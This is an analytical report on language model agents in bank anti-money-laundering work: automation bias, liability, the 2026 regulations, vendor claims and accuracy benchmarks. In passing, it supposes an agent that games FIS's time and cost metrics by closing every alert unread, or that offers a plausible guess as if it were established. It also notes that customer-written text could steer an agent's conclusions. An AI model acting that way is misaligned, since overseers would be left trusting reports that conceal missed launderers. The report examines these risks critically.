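Supporters of automation expect it to make analysts better. In *AML Workforce Transformation*, written for a company that sells compliance software, McLaughlin (2026) predicts that regulators will expect banks to move staff from repetitive tasks into higher-value roles. He gives no measurements, but the argument is reasonable. An investigator who spends half of each case copying account histories into a file could instead investigate why a grocery store buys so little stock.

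Medicine provides good evidence that people can do less of the work and get better results. In a Swedish trial with 105,934 women, AI support reduced the work of reading mammograms by 44%, and the number of cancers found rose from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women, according to Sánchez. Cancers found between screenings did not become more common, so the lighter workload does not seem to have led to more missed cancers. But the trial measured radiologists and software together, so it doesn't show that the radiologists' own skill improved.

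Evidence on unaided skill is thinner. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who learned colonoscopy with AI later performed better without it than conventionally trained doctors, but the study was retrospective and covered only six doctors. A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues found no decline in unaided detection after AI was introduced, which an accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls reassuring. The doctors who already found the most adenomas improved faster, while those who found the fewest did not change significantly. Pedersen and colleagues caution that doctors may improve over three years anyway.

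In anti-money-laundering work, it is hard to tell which tasks are merely clerical. A beginner who closes hundreds of false alarms learns what an honest grocery, a divorce or an inheritance looks like in a bank's records. The work is tedious, but it gives her something to compare later cases with. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues cite research on auditors suggesting that people build and keep expertise through this kind of detailed work. Automating the first level of review may therefore give a bank's current investigators more time for hard cases, unless the bank uses the savings to cut staff, but it may also leave the bank without a way to train their successors.

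### What a human check is worth

A bank that has a person review the software's decisions may assume that the two safeguards multiply. Suppose the software wrongly clears 10% of suspicious cases, and an investigator working alone would miss 20%. If their mistakes were unrelated, only 2% of suspicious cases would get past both of them. But suppose the investigator sees the recommendation to close and, because of it, catches only 30% of the software's mistakes. Then

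> cases missed = software's misses × (1 − reviewer's chance of catching them) = 10% × 70% = 7%

The bank misses more than three times as many cases as it expected. The investigator's review still helps, because the software alone would have missed 10%. She and the software together also do better than she would alone, provided she doesn't overrule the software when it is right, so automation bias alone doesn't justify removing the software. But if she had no chance of catching a mistake, her review would add cost without reducing the number of missed cases, even if the law required it.

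A bank can measure this chance by planting test cases. Airports already do something similar with threat image projection, which inserts an image of a gun or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. Screeners learn immediately whether they caught the planted threat, and those who fall below a monthly standard receive more training (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*).

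Planted cases can also improve performance. In their first experiment, Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T present in 10% of 250 ordinary trials. Students found more of these targets when the researchers added 50 trials with feedback, either scattered among the ordinary trials or grouped in the middle. False alarms stayed around 2% or lower. Later experiments suggested that the benefit came mainly from making targets seem more common, not from the feedback.

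The planted targets had to resemble the real ones. When students looked for both Ts and Os, the benefit for each letter depended on how often the researchers had planted it. A bank that planted only split cash deposits would probably do little to help its investigators notice false invoices. It would need examples of many laundering methods, including some that its rules rarely catch, and a way to remove the invented customers before anyone filed a report on them. Planted cases would also take up more staff time than at an airport. The experiment used one planted case for every five real ones, which adds little work when each takes three seconds but a lot when each takes an hour. A bank would need fewer planted cases just to measure how many errors its investigators catch. If they catch 30 of 100 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for their true catch rate is about 22 to 40%, which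 is precise enough to show that the check is weak.

Other attempts to counter the rarity effect have mostly failed. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven, including making people answer more slowly and having them work in pairs. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and these also increased false alarms. Other experiments with two searchers have had mixed results. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen, so a bank that already pays for a second reviewer may gain less from planting cases.

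Having people decide before they see the machine's answer is a better-supported measure against automation bias. Research summarized in *Trusting the Tool* found that this reduces over-reliance. It also removes much of the saving from automation, because the investigator has to do the whole case herself. A bank could still do it for a random sample of alerts, which would show how often investigators disagree with the software when they haven't seen its answer and give them regular practice working without it. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled practice of this kind for doctors, with separate records of how they perform with and without AI, though nobody seems to have tested whether the practice preserves skill.

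Explanations are less reliable. They can make people trust the machine more whether or not it is right, and they reduce over-reliance only when checking the answer is easy compared with working it out from scratch. If the software recommends closing the first grocer's alert and attaches the insurance policy that limits the cash in her safe, the investigator can check the reason in a minute. A note that the deposits are "consistent with a cash-intensive business" gives the investigator nothing to check, and it would also fit the drug dealer's shop.

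## Who is answerable when software makes the decision

When an investigator approves a bad recommendation and a launderer keeps his account, the law holds the bank responsible, whether the mistake began with the investigator, the software or the company that sold it. A bank can delegate the work of AML compliance to almost anyone, but it keeps the legal duty, which lawyers call non-delegable.

### Vendors, parent companies and contractors

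Merrill Lynch relied on its parent's alert software, and the SEC still fined Merrill. U.S. Bank allegedly followed its vendor's advice when it set a fixed number of alerts, and the bank paid the penalties. In June 2023 the federal bank regulators restated that a bank that hires a third party of any kind is as responsible for the activity as if its own staff had done it.

The bank usually bears the cost as well. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article, points out that vendors' contracts cap liability at 12 months of fees, and that since January 2026 insurers have had standard wording for excluding generative AI from general liability policies. Suppose a bank pays a vendor $2 million a year for a screening agent, and the agent's mistakes lead to a penalty of $185 million, the amount FinCEN assessed against U.S. Bank. The bank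 could recover about 1% of the penalty from the vendor. The vendor therefore has much less reason than the bank to look for mistakes, although it knows the software better.

Congress wrote a version of the principle into the Bank Secrecy Act in January 2021. The people who have and carry out the duty to run a bank's AML program must be in the United States, where regulators can supervise them, as FinCEN's *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026) recounts. Banks that commented on the requirement were worried about their overseas staff, and FinCEN has proposed a fairly relaxed reading. According to the law firm Paul Weiss, a bank would need a US-based AML officer to oversee daily compliance, but contractors abroad could still do some of the work. By the same logic, an agent could close alerts much as a contractor abroad does, provided that an officer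 in the United States answers for the program, although the requirement might seem to rule out software if read literally.

### Fines and signatures

A bank's shareholders pay its fines, so regulators sometimes pursue executives too. In March 2020 FinCEN fined Michael LaFontaine, U.S. Bank's former chief operational risk officer, $450,000 for failing to prevent the violations during his tenure. FinCEN held him responsible, though reviewing alerts was not his job, because he had overseen the compliance program at various times and subordinates and regulators had warned him about the alert caps.

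An earlier case had established that FinCEN could hold an individual liable for a company's defective AML program. Thomas Haider, the former chief compliance officer of the money transmitter MoneyGram, argued that only the company could be liable, but a federal court in Minnesota rejected that argument in 2016. Haider settled the next year for $250,000 and agreed not to work in compliance at any money transmitter for three years.

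Penalties like these depend heavily on what the officer knew. U.S. Bank's staff had tested the thresholds and put their concerns in writing, which made it hard for an executive to claim he didn't know. If an agent wrongly closes the same kind of case thousands of times and nobody tests it, the officer in charge may never receive a warning. FinCEN could still argue that he was reckless, but it would have a weaker case.

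New York's financial regulator tries to prevent this kind of ignorance with its Part 504 rule, which took effect in 2017. By April 15 each year, a firm's board or a senior officer must certify that, to the best of their knowledge, its transaction monitoring and sanctions screening comply with the rule. The firm must identify every source of relevant data, check that the data reach the monitoring system completely and accurately, and test the system from end to end before and after it goes live. A firm that did this properly would have found the partial feed that caused UBS to lose wires.

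The regulator's 2015 draft was stricter. It provided for criminal penalties for false certifications, and it would have barred firms from altering their monitoring to make up for having too few staff to review the alerts, which is almost exactly what U.S. Bank did. The final rule contains neither provision. It also covers only firms that New York charters or licenses, so it doesn't apply to national banks such as U.S. Bank, TD and Bank of America.

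Part 504 has some force. In August 2022 the regulator fined Robinhood Crypto, a cryptocurrency trading firm, $30 million, partly because the firm had certified its compliance when it shouldn't have. Robinhood's fault was that it still monitored transactions by hand when it had far too many for that. The rule allows manual or automated monitoring, and the signatory vouches that the method works. An officer who signs for a language model agent would also need evidence that it works, and the vendor's assurance is unlikely to satisfy an examiner.

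### How supervisors treated models

For 15 years, the main American guidance on checking banks' models was a 2011 document that the Federal Reserve called SR 11-7. It defined a model broadly, as a quantitative method that uses theories and assumptions to turn data into estimates. Banks were to review each model at least once a year, have independent people validate it, obtain evidence from vendors about how their products were developed, and plan for a vendor's failure. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the old and new guidance, notes that the 2011 document was formally nonbinding but did not state this, and that its references to "supervisory expectations" left banks unsure what would happen if they departed from it.

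In 2021 the regulators explained how the 2011 guidance, which they described as nonbinding, applied to AML software. They left each bank to decide whether a system was a model. A simple tool that flagged transactions based on one factor did not count as a model, and neither did a system that added up cash deposits for currency transaction reports.

On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced both documents. The new guidance, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2, defines a model as a "complex" quantitative method and excludes rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. It also excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions, because they are "novel and rapidly evolving," according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

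| System | Under the 2011 and 2021 documents | Since April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed rule for cash deposits | The bank decided whether it was a model | Excluded, unless it rests on a statistical or similar theory |
| A machine learning model that scores alerts | Covered | Covered, but mainly for banks with over $30 billion in assets |
| A language model agent that closes alerts | Not mentioned, though the definition was broad | Excluded |

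The guidance therefore covers the scoring models of the past decade, but not the agents that may replace them or most of the rules that came before them. Where it applies, it is also less strict, and it sets no schedule for validation. For a vendor's model, it describes sound practice as understanding the product, monitoring it and analyzing its results. Supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for not following the guidance.

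There is a reasonable case for leaving agents out. The 2011 guidance assumed that a model would stay much the same between annual reviews, but a bank that validates an agent in January may be running it on a different language model by June. The American Bankers Association, a trade group, welcomed the change as making room for responsible innovation. The American Banker article agrees that applying the old guidance rigidly had slowed thoughtful deployment, but it criticizes the regulators for removing a framework that didn't fit without replacing it. It asks whether a bank could name the individual accountable for each agent in its critical processes "without making a phone call first."

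The exclusion does not exempt a bank's use of agents from the law. The bank must still report suspicious activity, screen for sanctions, operate safely and soundly, and maintain an AML program with internal controls, independent testing, training and a responsible officer. Sullivan & Cromwell point to a footnote in the new guidance under which regulators may still act if poor management of a model leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. They add that banks should apply their ordinary risk management to agents. In April there was no relevant guidance on agents, but a bank could still face a penalty for reports its agent failed to file.

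The agencies promised in April to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents, "in the near future," but do not appear to have published it by early December. Meanwhile, examiners had begun asking banks about AI during routine examinations, according to *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026). *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that in September the umbrella group for state regulators, which supervise about 79% of American banks, published questions and risk tiers that state examiners may use.

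The OCC then partly filled the gap. On November 4 it gave its examiners a framework for reviewing what it now calls "super intelligence," its term for everything the law previously called AI. The framework mainly concerns generative and agentic systems. It suggests judging a use by its potential consequences, how much the bank has delegated and how closely people oversee it, rather than by how advanced the technology is. For example, a simple rule-based agent that can initiate payments could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write drafts (OCC, 2026).

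This is a better way to classify AML software than by technique. An agent that drafts SARs for an investigator to correct is less dangerous than one that closes alerts nobody will see again, even if both use the same language model. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that the framework also suggests monitoring rare events that could cause serious harm, as well as average performance. Monitoring rare events matters in AML because an agent that closed every alert would be right most of the time. But the framework creates no expectations for banks, so an examiner can use it to ask questions but cannot cite a bank for failing to follow it. The OCC used AI to help prepare the framework, and a human reviewed, edited and approved it.

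### FinCEN's proposed program rule

FinCEN wants to give banks a reason to use AI. On April 7, 2026, it proposed new requirements for AML programs. Before taking enforcement action against a bank, or giving its view on another regulator's action, FinCEN would have to consider, among other factors, whether the bank does innovative work with "demonstrable outputs" that prove its program effective, including through effective use of AI. Paul Weiss reads this as making AI a mitigating factor. FinCEN also promises that banks that experiment responsibly will face no additional risk of enforcement solely for using new technology.

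The credit depends on what counts as an output. A bank can easily show that its agent reduced false alarms or produced more SARs per alert, but recall is harder to show. A bank with the narrow software described earlier, which caught a tenth of launderers and raised few false alarms, might therefore present its program as a success. FinCEN could avoid this by giving credit for tests of what the agent missed, so that a bank that published a high miss rate would be better off than one that had never measured it.

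The proposal would also limit punishment. It distinguishes between establishing a program, which means designing it properly, and maintaining it, which means carrying it out. If a bank had established its program, regulators could take major action over how the bank maintained it only for a "significant or systemic failure." They would have to notify FinCEN at least 30 days beforehand and consider its views.

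Most of the serious failures in earlier cases would still qualify. FinCEN's examples include repeatedly ignoring warnings because of inadequate resources, as U.S. Bank did, and monitoring that fails to capture "material volumes or types of transactions," as TD's did. They also include data problems, although it is less clear whether losing 5% of one kind of wire, as UBS did, would be significant enough. UBS Financial Services could not have used that defense anyway, because the limit protects banks, not brokers.

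It is harder to predict how the rule would treat a bank that caps its alerts. FinCEN doesn't intend to second-guess a bank's "reasonable determinations" about where to put its resources, and an executive could describe a high threshold as a decision to concentrate on greater risks. But FinCEN also gives the example of a bank that continues to treat a type of activity as low risk after its own testing shows that it is high risk. That program would not be reasonably designed, so the bank would have failed to establish it and would lose the protection. A bank with test results like U.S. Bank's would probably lose the protection too, but one that had never sampled below its threshold might not.

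Supporters argue that the current system rewards paperwork. Treasury Secretary Bessent has criticized supervisors' "zero-tolerance focus on process and documentation," and FinCEN wants to replace "check-the-box" exercises with work on the most serious threats. The evidence on defensive reporting partly supports them. A bank that fears punishment for any small lapse has good reason to keep an old rule that produces useless alerts, because an examiner is more likely to question a decision to remove the rule than the rule itself.

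Critics of the lighter approach worry that supervisors will act too late. According to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*, the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat urged regulators in October to drop other recent policies that make it harder to criticize banks, because they could obstruct oversight of AI-enabled risks. Pape (2026) reported in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that state attorneys general have asked Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies that left AI agents out of their guidance. On December 3, Appel (2026) reported in *Weak US AML rules leave financial system vulnerable to criminals* that the Financial Action Task Force and two other international bodies had found that the United States was falling short against money laundering. That assessment covered the whole American system,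 so it doesn't show what the proposed rule would do.

The timing objection is especially strong for agents, because one faulty instruction affects every case an agent handles. An examiner who found 20 wrongly closed alerts might call them isolated errors, even if the same fault had wrongly closed 20,000. The rule would work better if regulators treated a fault in shared software as systemic from the start, even when they had seen only a few of its results.

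The comment period ended on June 9. The Federal Reserve, which had not joined the other banking agencies in April, proposed a matching rule in July. Morrison Foerster still described the rules as proposals on October 26, and FinCEN does not appear to have issued a final rule since. FinCEN has proposed giving institutions 12 months to comply after a final rule, so banks are unlikely to work under the new standard before late 2027.

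### Europe, Hong Kong and Singapore

The European Union is the only one of these jurisdictions with a binding rule written specifically for automated AML decisions. Its Anti-Money Laundering Regulation, which applies from July 10, 2027, allows banks to make decisions with automated processes or AI on three conditions:

- the system uses only data that the bank obtained through customer due diligence, which includes its continuing monitoring of the account;
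- there is "meaningful human intervention" in any decision to accept, refuse or keep a customer, to carry out or refuse a one-off transaction, or to apply more or less due diligence;
- the customer can obtain an explanation and challenge the decision, except where it concerns a suspicious transaction report.

If software at a Paris bank recommended dropping the first grocer as a customer, a person would have to intervene in the decision, and the grocer could demand an explanation. An American bank could explain its decision to her but wouldn't have to. Closing an alert is not on the European list of decisions that require human intervention, so a European bank could apparently let an agent close the second grocer's alert without anyone reading it. The bank would still be liable if it should have reported him.

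The regulation also restricts what a bank can outsource. A vendor may run the monitoring, but the bank must approve the criteria for detecting suspicious transactions. It must also be able to show supervisors that it understands what the vendor does and why. A bank that bought an agent and accepted the vendor's default instructions would struggle to meet that requirement.

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. The people in charge of such a system must be able to override or stop it and must be aware of automation bias. Systems that assess a person's creditworthiness are high-risk, but those that detect financial fraud are not. The high-risk list doesn't mention AML monitoring, so these duties don't apply to most such software, though some uses of biometric identification could make a system high-risk.

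The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA) has asked banks with significant operations in Hong Kong to study the use of AI in monitoring and draw up plans, and it is tracking their progress. According to its *Supporting A.I. Adoption in Fighting Financial Crime* (2026), where AI influences a decision, responsibility "remains firmly with senior management and Boards." They must be able to explain how a model works, how the bank validates its results and how it manages over-reliance. Many firms may not be ready for this. More than half of financial institutions use AI in their risk functions, but fewer than a third have fully integrated arrangements for governing it, according to the same document.

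On October 7, 2026, Singapore issued guidelines that cover all financial institutions and all kinds of AI. They call for clear accountability and controls proportionate to the risk, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026). Firms answer for AI that third parties develop or operate, as CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports. The requirements on oversight take effect in October 2027 and those on life-cycle controls for AI systems a year later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. Tan's *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (2026) reports that the regulator will consult in 2027 on whether agents need additional guidance. In July, the regulator had published a paper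 with banks and technology firms that proposes safeguards for agents carrying out financial tasks.

| | What the rules ask of people | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Someone must intervene in decisions about accepting, refusing or keeping a customer and about the level of due diligence; closing an alert is not listed | Binding from July 2027 |
| United States | An officer must be accountable for the program; OCC examiners may also ask whether staff can intervene | The program duty is binding; the OCC's framework is not |
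| Hong Kong | Boards and senior managers must be accountable and able to explain the system | Supervisory expectation |
| Singapore | The institution must be accountable, with oversight in proportion to risk | Guidelines, phased in from October 2027 |

None of the four has a general rule that a person must decide every alert.

### Approving 200 recommendations a day

Suppose a reviewer receives 200 recommendations a day from an agent, all to close alerts, and approves each one with a click. In the OCC's terminology, he is a "human in the loop" because he approves the output before the bank acts on it. (A "human on the loop" watches the system and can step in.) He counts as a "human in the loop" whether or not his review has any effect on the outcome.

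European data protection authorities have set out a test for decisions that seriously affect a person. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. This reviewer may well have the authority and competence, but in a seven-hour day he has about two minutes for each case, too little to compare a grocer's deposits with her card sales and read her insurance policy. If a proper check takes ten minutes, 200 cases need almost five reviewers.

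The EU's highest court has also looked beyond who formally makes the decision. In 2023 it ruled on SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculated scores for lenders. The court held that producing a score was itself an automated decision if the lender relied heavily on it in deciding whether to grant credit. A court might apply the same reasoning to a bank's AI agent if staff approve nearly all its recommendations to drop customers. The argument would be weaker for closed alerts, because closing an alert rarely harms the customer.

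A high approval rate doesn't prove that the reviewer is careless. If the agent is right 99% of the time, a perfect reviewer would approve 198 of the 200 and one who reads nothing would approve all 200, a difference a manager could easily overlook. The bank would have to plant errors to find out how many the reviewer catches.

The bank could also use the reviewer's time better. If two of each day's 200 cases contained errors, a reviewer who properly checked 42 cases at random and caught 80% of the errors in them would find about one error every three days. If the bank could instead give him the 42 most doubtful cases, and these contained half of the errors, he would find about four every five days. If the errors were obvious, he might find even more by skimming all 200 cases, but a competent agent's remaining errors probably aren't obvious.

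The other 158 alerts would then close without human review, and the bank would have to admit it. Many compliance officers would find that uncomfortable, and a regulator who insists on a signature for every case might forbid it. But this arrangement would catch more launderers than having someone sign off on every alert without time to read them, and the board and the examiners could see how much the bank had delegated.

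Nominal review also affects who gets the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed for an automated system he had little control over. The reviewer's name is on all 200 closures, including the launderer's, though someone else chose the agent and set his quota. FinCEN's case against LaFontaine is a better precedent, because the agency penalized an executive who had been warned about the caps, not the analysts who worked the alerts they were given.

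## What language model agents do in compliance work, and how well

Banks say they use language model agents mostly to gather evidence and draft documents for human investigators. Banks and vendors report large time savings but have published almost nothing about how often the agents are right. Academic studies measure accuracy, though mostly on public or artificial data. In these studies, language models compare names far better than older software, but an agent that traced stolen cryptocurrency found less than 2% of the relevant transfers in the three largest cases.

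### How an agent handles one alert

A language model only produces text, so an agent also needs ordinary software. This software gives the model its instructions, the alert and a list of tools, such as a query to the account database or a web search. When the model writes a request to use a tool, the software carries it out and adds the result to the text. The model then reads the longer text and writes its next request. The cycle ends when the model writes a conclusion or reaches a limit on the number of rounds. In a long case, the software may replace the earlier text with a summary, which can omit details that seemed minor at the time.

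Suppose an agent receives the alert on the grocer who banks a drug dealer's cash.

| What the agent does | What it finds or produces | What the bank has delegated to it |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the alert | Four cash deposits under $10,000, totaling $36,100 | Nothing yet, since the monitoring software chose and ranked the alert |
| Queries the bank's records | The shop buys little stock, and the cash leaves within a day for an unrelated company | Gathering evidence |
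| Searches for news about the owner | Two articles about a man with the same name | Gathering evidence |
| Weighs the evidence | The stock is too small for the takings, and the articles concern somebody else | Recommending |
| Writes a rationale | A draft that proposes a SAR and links each claim to a record | Recommending |
| Files the SAR, or closes the alert, without review | A final outcome | Deciding |

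The agent chooses which records to open. If it never looks at a shop's payments to suppliers, the investigator receives a tidy file in which the shop looks ordinary. Investigators who do their own research know which records they skipped, but when an agent does the research, they know this only if its file lists the searches.

The honest grocer's alert is difficult because the bank's records don't explain why every deposit is under $10,000. Her card sales and supplier payments fit a busy shop, but the reason for the deposit sizes is in her insurance policy, which the bank doesn't have. The agent should report that the question is open and suggest that someone ask her, rather than offer a plausible guess as a less careful agent would.

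### What agents add to rules and scores

A rule or a scoring model can use the grocer's insurance policy only if somebody has built a field for it. An agent can read the policy directly, along with an investigator's old note, a payment reference or a letter from the customer.

This matters most for working out who somebody is. *How LLMs are changing screening* (2026), by OpenSanctions, which compiles data on sanctioned and politically exposed people, gives the example of asking friends which Stephen they are talking about. They will mention his school or an ex-partner, not his tax number. For most of its history, compliance software could not use that kind of context automatically. But customers and strangers write some of the text that an agent reads, so they may be able to influence its conclusions.

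An agent also gives its reasons in sentences, which can connect the inputs that a scoring model might list as having raised a score. For example, an agent might write that a grocery took in $36,100 in two weeks but spent only $2,000 on stock, when it should have spent most of the money there. An investigator can check both figures and see why they matter.

When the honest grocer's policy arrives, the investigator can add it to the file and ask the agent whether its recommendation changes, whereas a rule would produce the same alert again. A changed answer is not necessarily better, since the model may be reacting to the hint in the question rather than to the document. A bank could test this by adding an irrelevant document and asking the same question.

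Agents don't need to be trained on a bank's past reports, so they can avoid learning from the biased labels in them. But an agent can still pick up the bias if the bank gives it old cases as examples or grades it on how often it agrees with investigators.

### What banks and vendors report

On May 4, 2026, FIS, a large supplier of banking software, announced that it was building a Financial Crimes AI Agent with the AI company Anthropic, using Anthropic's Claude models (FIS, 2026). When a case opens, the agent collects evidence from the bank's systems, compares the activity with known laundering methods and brings the riskiest cases to an investigator. The first banks to work on it with FIS were BMO, a large Canadian bank, and Amalgamated Bank, a much smaller one in New York. FIS planned a wider release in the second half of the year.

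The announcement is a little ambiguous about how much the agent should do. The chief executive of FIS said that every bank "wants AI that acts, not just assists," while Anthropic's head of financial services said that "every decision stays with the investigator." The workflow it describes fits the second statement better, because the agent ranks cases, gathers evidence and reaches conclusions that amount to recommendations, while a person makes the decisions.

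FIS named the cost of a case, the amount of low-value manual work and the time a review takes as its three measures for evaluating the agent. An agent could do well on all three while missing money launderers, and it would do best by closing every alert without reading it.

In November, PYMNTS's *Barclays, Citadel and BNY Put Anthropic’s Claude to Work* (2026) reported that FIS and Amalgamated expect the agent to cut investigation time by about 98%. This projection would reduce a three-hour case to less than four minutes. If those four minutes include the investigator's own reading, the investigator can't check much of the evidence and would have almost no real control over the decision. If the 98% covers only gathering evidence, the investigator can take as long as needed to review it, but the bank will save much less time overall.

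First National Bank of Omaha, which has $34.6 billion in assets, says its agents halve the time needed to research fraud, sanctions and money-laundering alerts, according to Crosman (2026), in *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime*. The bank's vendor, Nasdaq Verafin, reports in *FNBO Seizes the Agentic AI Advantage* that the bank spends 50% less time on sanctions alerts and on enhanced due diligence, the closer checks that banks make on riskier customers. The bank's own figure covers only research time, so the saving on a whole case could be smaller. If research takes two hours of a three-hour case, halving it shortens the case by a third.

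David Dawson, the Omaha bank's AML officer, also argues that an agent improves the quality of investigations by giving every investigator the same initial information, which doesn't happen when they collect it by hand from several systems. This is plausible, since an investigator can't weigh a record he never found. But the case study doesn't include figures for how often investigators reached the right answer before or after the bank adopted the agent.

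Pindrop, a vendor, does claim better accuracy at the same bank. Its *How Fraud Assist Brought AI Efficiency to FNBO’s Fraud Case Investigation* reports that a generative AI tool made fraud investigations 35 to 40% faster, saving 11 to 13 minutes a case, and lists a 50% "lift in decision accuracy." Pindrop credits that lift to signals from another of its products, so it isn't evidence that the language model improved judgment. The cases also involved fraud, where a bank can more often find out what happened.

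Reports on other compliance work also emphasize time saved. First Internet Bank used agents to cut the time needed to review a small business loan application from 8–10 hours to less than one, according to PYMNTS's *First Internet Bank Bets AI Means More Loans, Not Fewer People* (2026). A loan review mostly checks an application against written requirements, which makes it easier to automate than a judgment about where a customer's cash came from.

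None of these firms describes an agent that closes AML alerts on its own. Another bank may already have one, but it would have little reason to say so, and because American law doesn't require a bank to document a decision not to file a suspicious activity report, outsiders might not find out until something went wrong.

### Comparing names and searching the news

The strongest research result is in sanctions screening. Screening software commonly uses fuzzy matching, which scores how similar two names are, for example by counting the letter changes needed to turn one into the other. In a Federal Reserve staff paper, *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, Allen and Hatfield (2025) compared common fuzzy matching methods with four families of language models. Over a range of realistic thresholds, the language models produced on average 92% fewer false positives than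 the best fuzzy method, and their detection rate was 11% higher. If the fuzzy method caught 80 of 100 listed people, an 11% higher rate would mean the language models caught about 89.

Starling got about 48,000 alerts when it rescreened its customers. If nearly all of them were false, a 92% cut in false alerts would have left about 3,800 for staff to read.

The drawback is that the language models were on average more than 10,000 times slower, so a comparison that takes a thousandth of a second would take them more than ten seconds. Using smaller models would help somewhat, since they did about as well as larger ones from the same families. Allen and Hatfield expect that banks will need tiered systems for fast payments, and that slower work, such as opening accounts, could rely more on language models.

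In the simplest tiered system, a fuzzy matcher checks every name and passes possible matches to a language model. This keeps most of the reduction in false alarms but loses the gain in detection, because the language model never checks a listed person whom the fuzzy matcher missed. The sanctioned customer at Halifax, whose passport spelled his name differently from the list, would still have got through. The bank could loosen the fuzzy matcher so that it passes on more names, but this would take more computing.

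News searches require more judgment, since the agent has to decide which articles concern the customer and whether they matter. *An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media Screening in AML Compliance* (Chernakov, Jafarnejad and Frank, 2026) describes an agent that takes a name and reads the first ten Google results. For each page, a language model rates from 0 to 1 whether the page describes this person, how negative the description is, and how risky the person's activity is. The model then reviews all the answers and gives the person a final score from 0 to 1. The researchers ran the agent with three language models on four groups of public names.

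| Group | Average score, lowest to highest of the three models |
|---|---|
| Prolific computer science researchers | 0.015 to 0.029 |
| Politically exposed persons | 0.063 to 0.087 |
| People on regulators' watchlists | 0.167 to 0.179 |
| People under US sanctions | 0.730 to 0.863 |

The gap between the researchers and the sanctioned people is wide, but these two groups are also the easiest to tell apart. A search for a sanctioned person tends to return pages about the sanctions, so the agent may just be reading that the person is sanctioned, and the bank already has the sanctions list. A prolific researcher's first ten results are probably publications and university pages.

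The people in the watchlist group are more like the customers a bank needs help identifying. Regulators had fined, banned or warned about many of them, yet their average score was below 0.2. Either the agent rated many of the matters as minor, or the matters didn't appear in the first ten results. A bank can't tell from these averages how many such customers it would miss.

Chernakov and colleagues argue that keyword searches produce too many false positives, but they did not compare their agent with one, and they give no error rates for the agent. The agent reads only English sources, which is a serious gap for customers whose history is recorded in another language. It can also confuse people who share a name, which is usually a bigger problem for a grocer with a common name than for a computer scientist with hundreds of publications.

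### Sorting alerts

An agent that recommends what to do with an alert has a harder job than one that compares names. Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026), in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, tested a system that proposes to dismiss, monitor or escalate each alert. It works in four stages:

1. The system retrieves a small bundle of evidence: policy documents, the customer's profile, the transactions and similar old cases.
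2. The language model makes a recommendation. It must cite items from the bundle and separate the evidence for its view from evidence that is contrary or missing.
3. A checking program looks for invented citations and wrong amounts or dates, and sends the draft back if it finds any.
4. The system changes or removes a key fact and runs the model again, to see whether the recommendation and the reasons change as they should. The researchers call this a counterfactual check.

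The tests used artificial data, mainly a set of 20,000 alerts generated from a statistical model of records at Spar Nord, a Danish bank. The next table shows the published precision and recall as counts for a batch containing 100 suspicious alerts.

| System | Alerts escalated | Suspicious alerts found | Suspicious alerts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 433 | 78 | 22 |
| Decision-tree model | 157 | 66 | 34 |
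| Graph neural network | 154 | 71 | 29 |
| Language model alone | 194 | 60 | 40 |
| Language model with retrieved evidence | 149 | 73 | 27 |
| The same, with counterfactual checks | 142 | 75 | 25 |

A language model that saw only the alert summary and some transactions did worse than both of the older machine learning methods. Adding retrieved evidence accounted for most of the full system's improvement over that model. The full system caught four more suspicious alerts than the graph neural network, with 12 fewer escalations. That is a small lead to rely on in an artificial data set, but the written reasons would be useful to investigators even if the two methods were equally accurate. The rules missed the fewest suspicious alerts but escalated about three times as many alerts.

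The language model probably performed better on this data than it would in a bank. The researchers wrote the policy documents themselves as short, indexed texts and generated standardized summaries of old cases, while a bank's real files contain abbreviations, contradictions and unfinished notes. They don't name the language models they tested, which makes the result hard to repeat or compare with current models. Torres and colleagues acknowledge that gains on artificial data may not carry over to a bank. They recommend running such a system on a bank's historical alerts before it affects any decisions.

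### Following stolen money

The most demanding test, *AMLBench* (Fu, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), used 24 real cryptocurrency crimes from 2018 to 2025 and about 5 million transfers recorded on the Ethereum blockchain, a public ledger. An agent started with 14 known transfers on average and had up to 50 rounds to find the rest of the laundering network. It could look up an account's payments, search for transfers, and ask for possible links, such as a sum that someone had split into smaller ones.

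Averaged over the 24 cases, the agent using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found 60% of the relevant transfers, and 81% of the transfers it submitted were correct. But these averages give a case with 20 relevant transfers the same weight as one with 431,719. In the three largest cases, the agent found less than 2% of the relevant transfers. Across all 24 cases, it found about 12,000 of some 692,000, or 1.7%.

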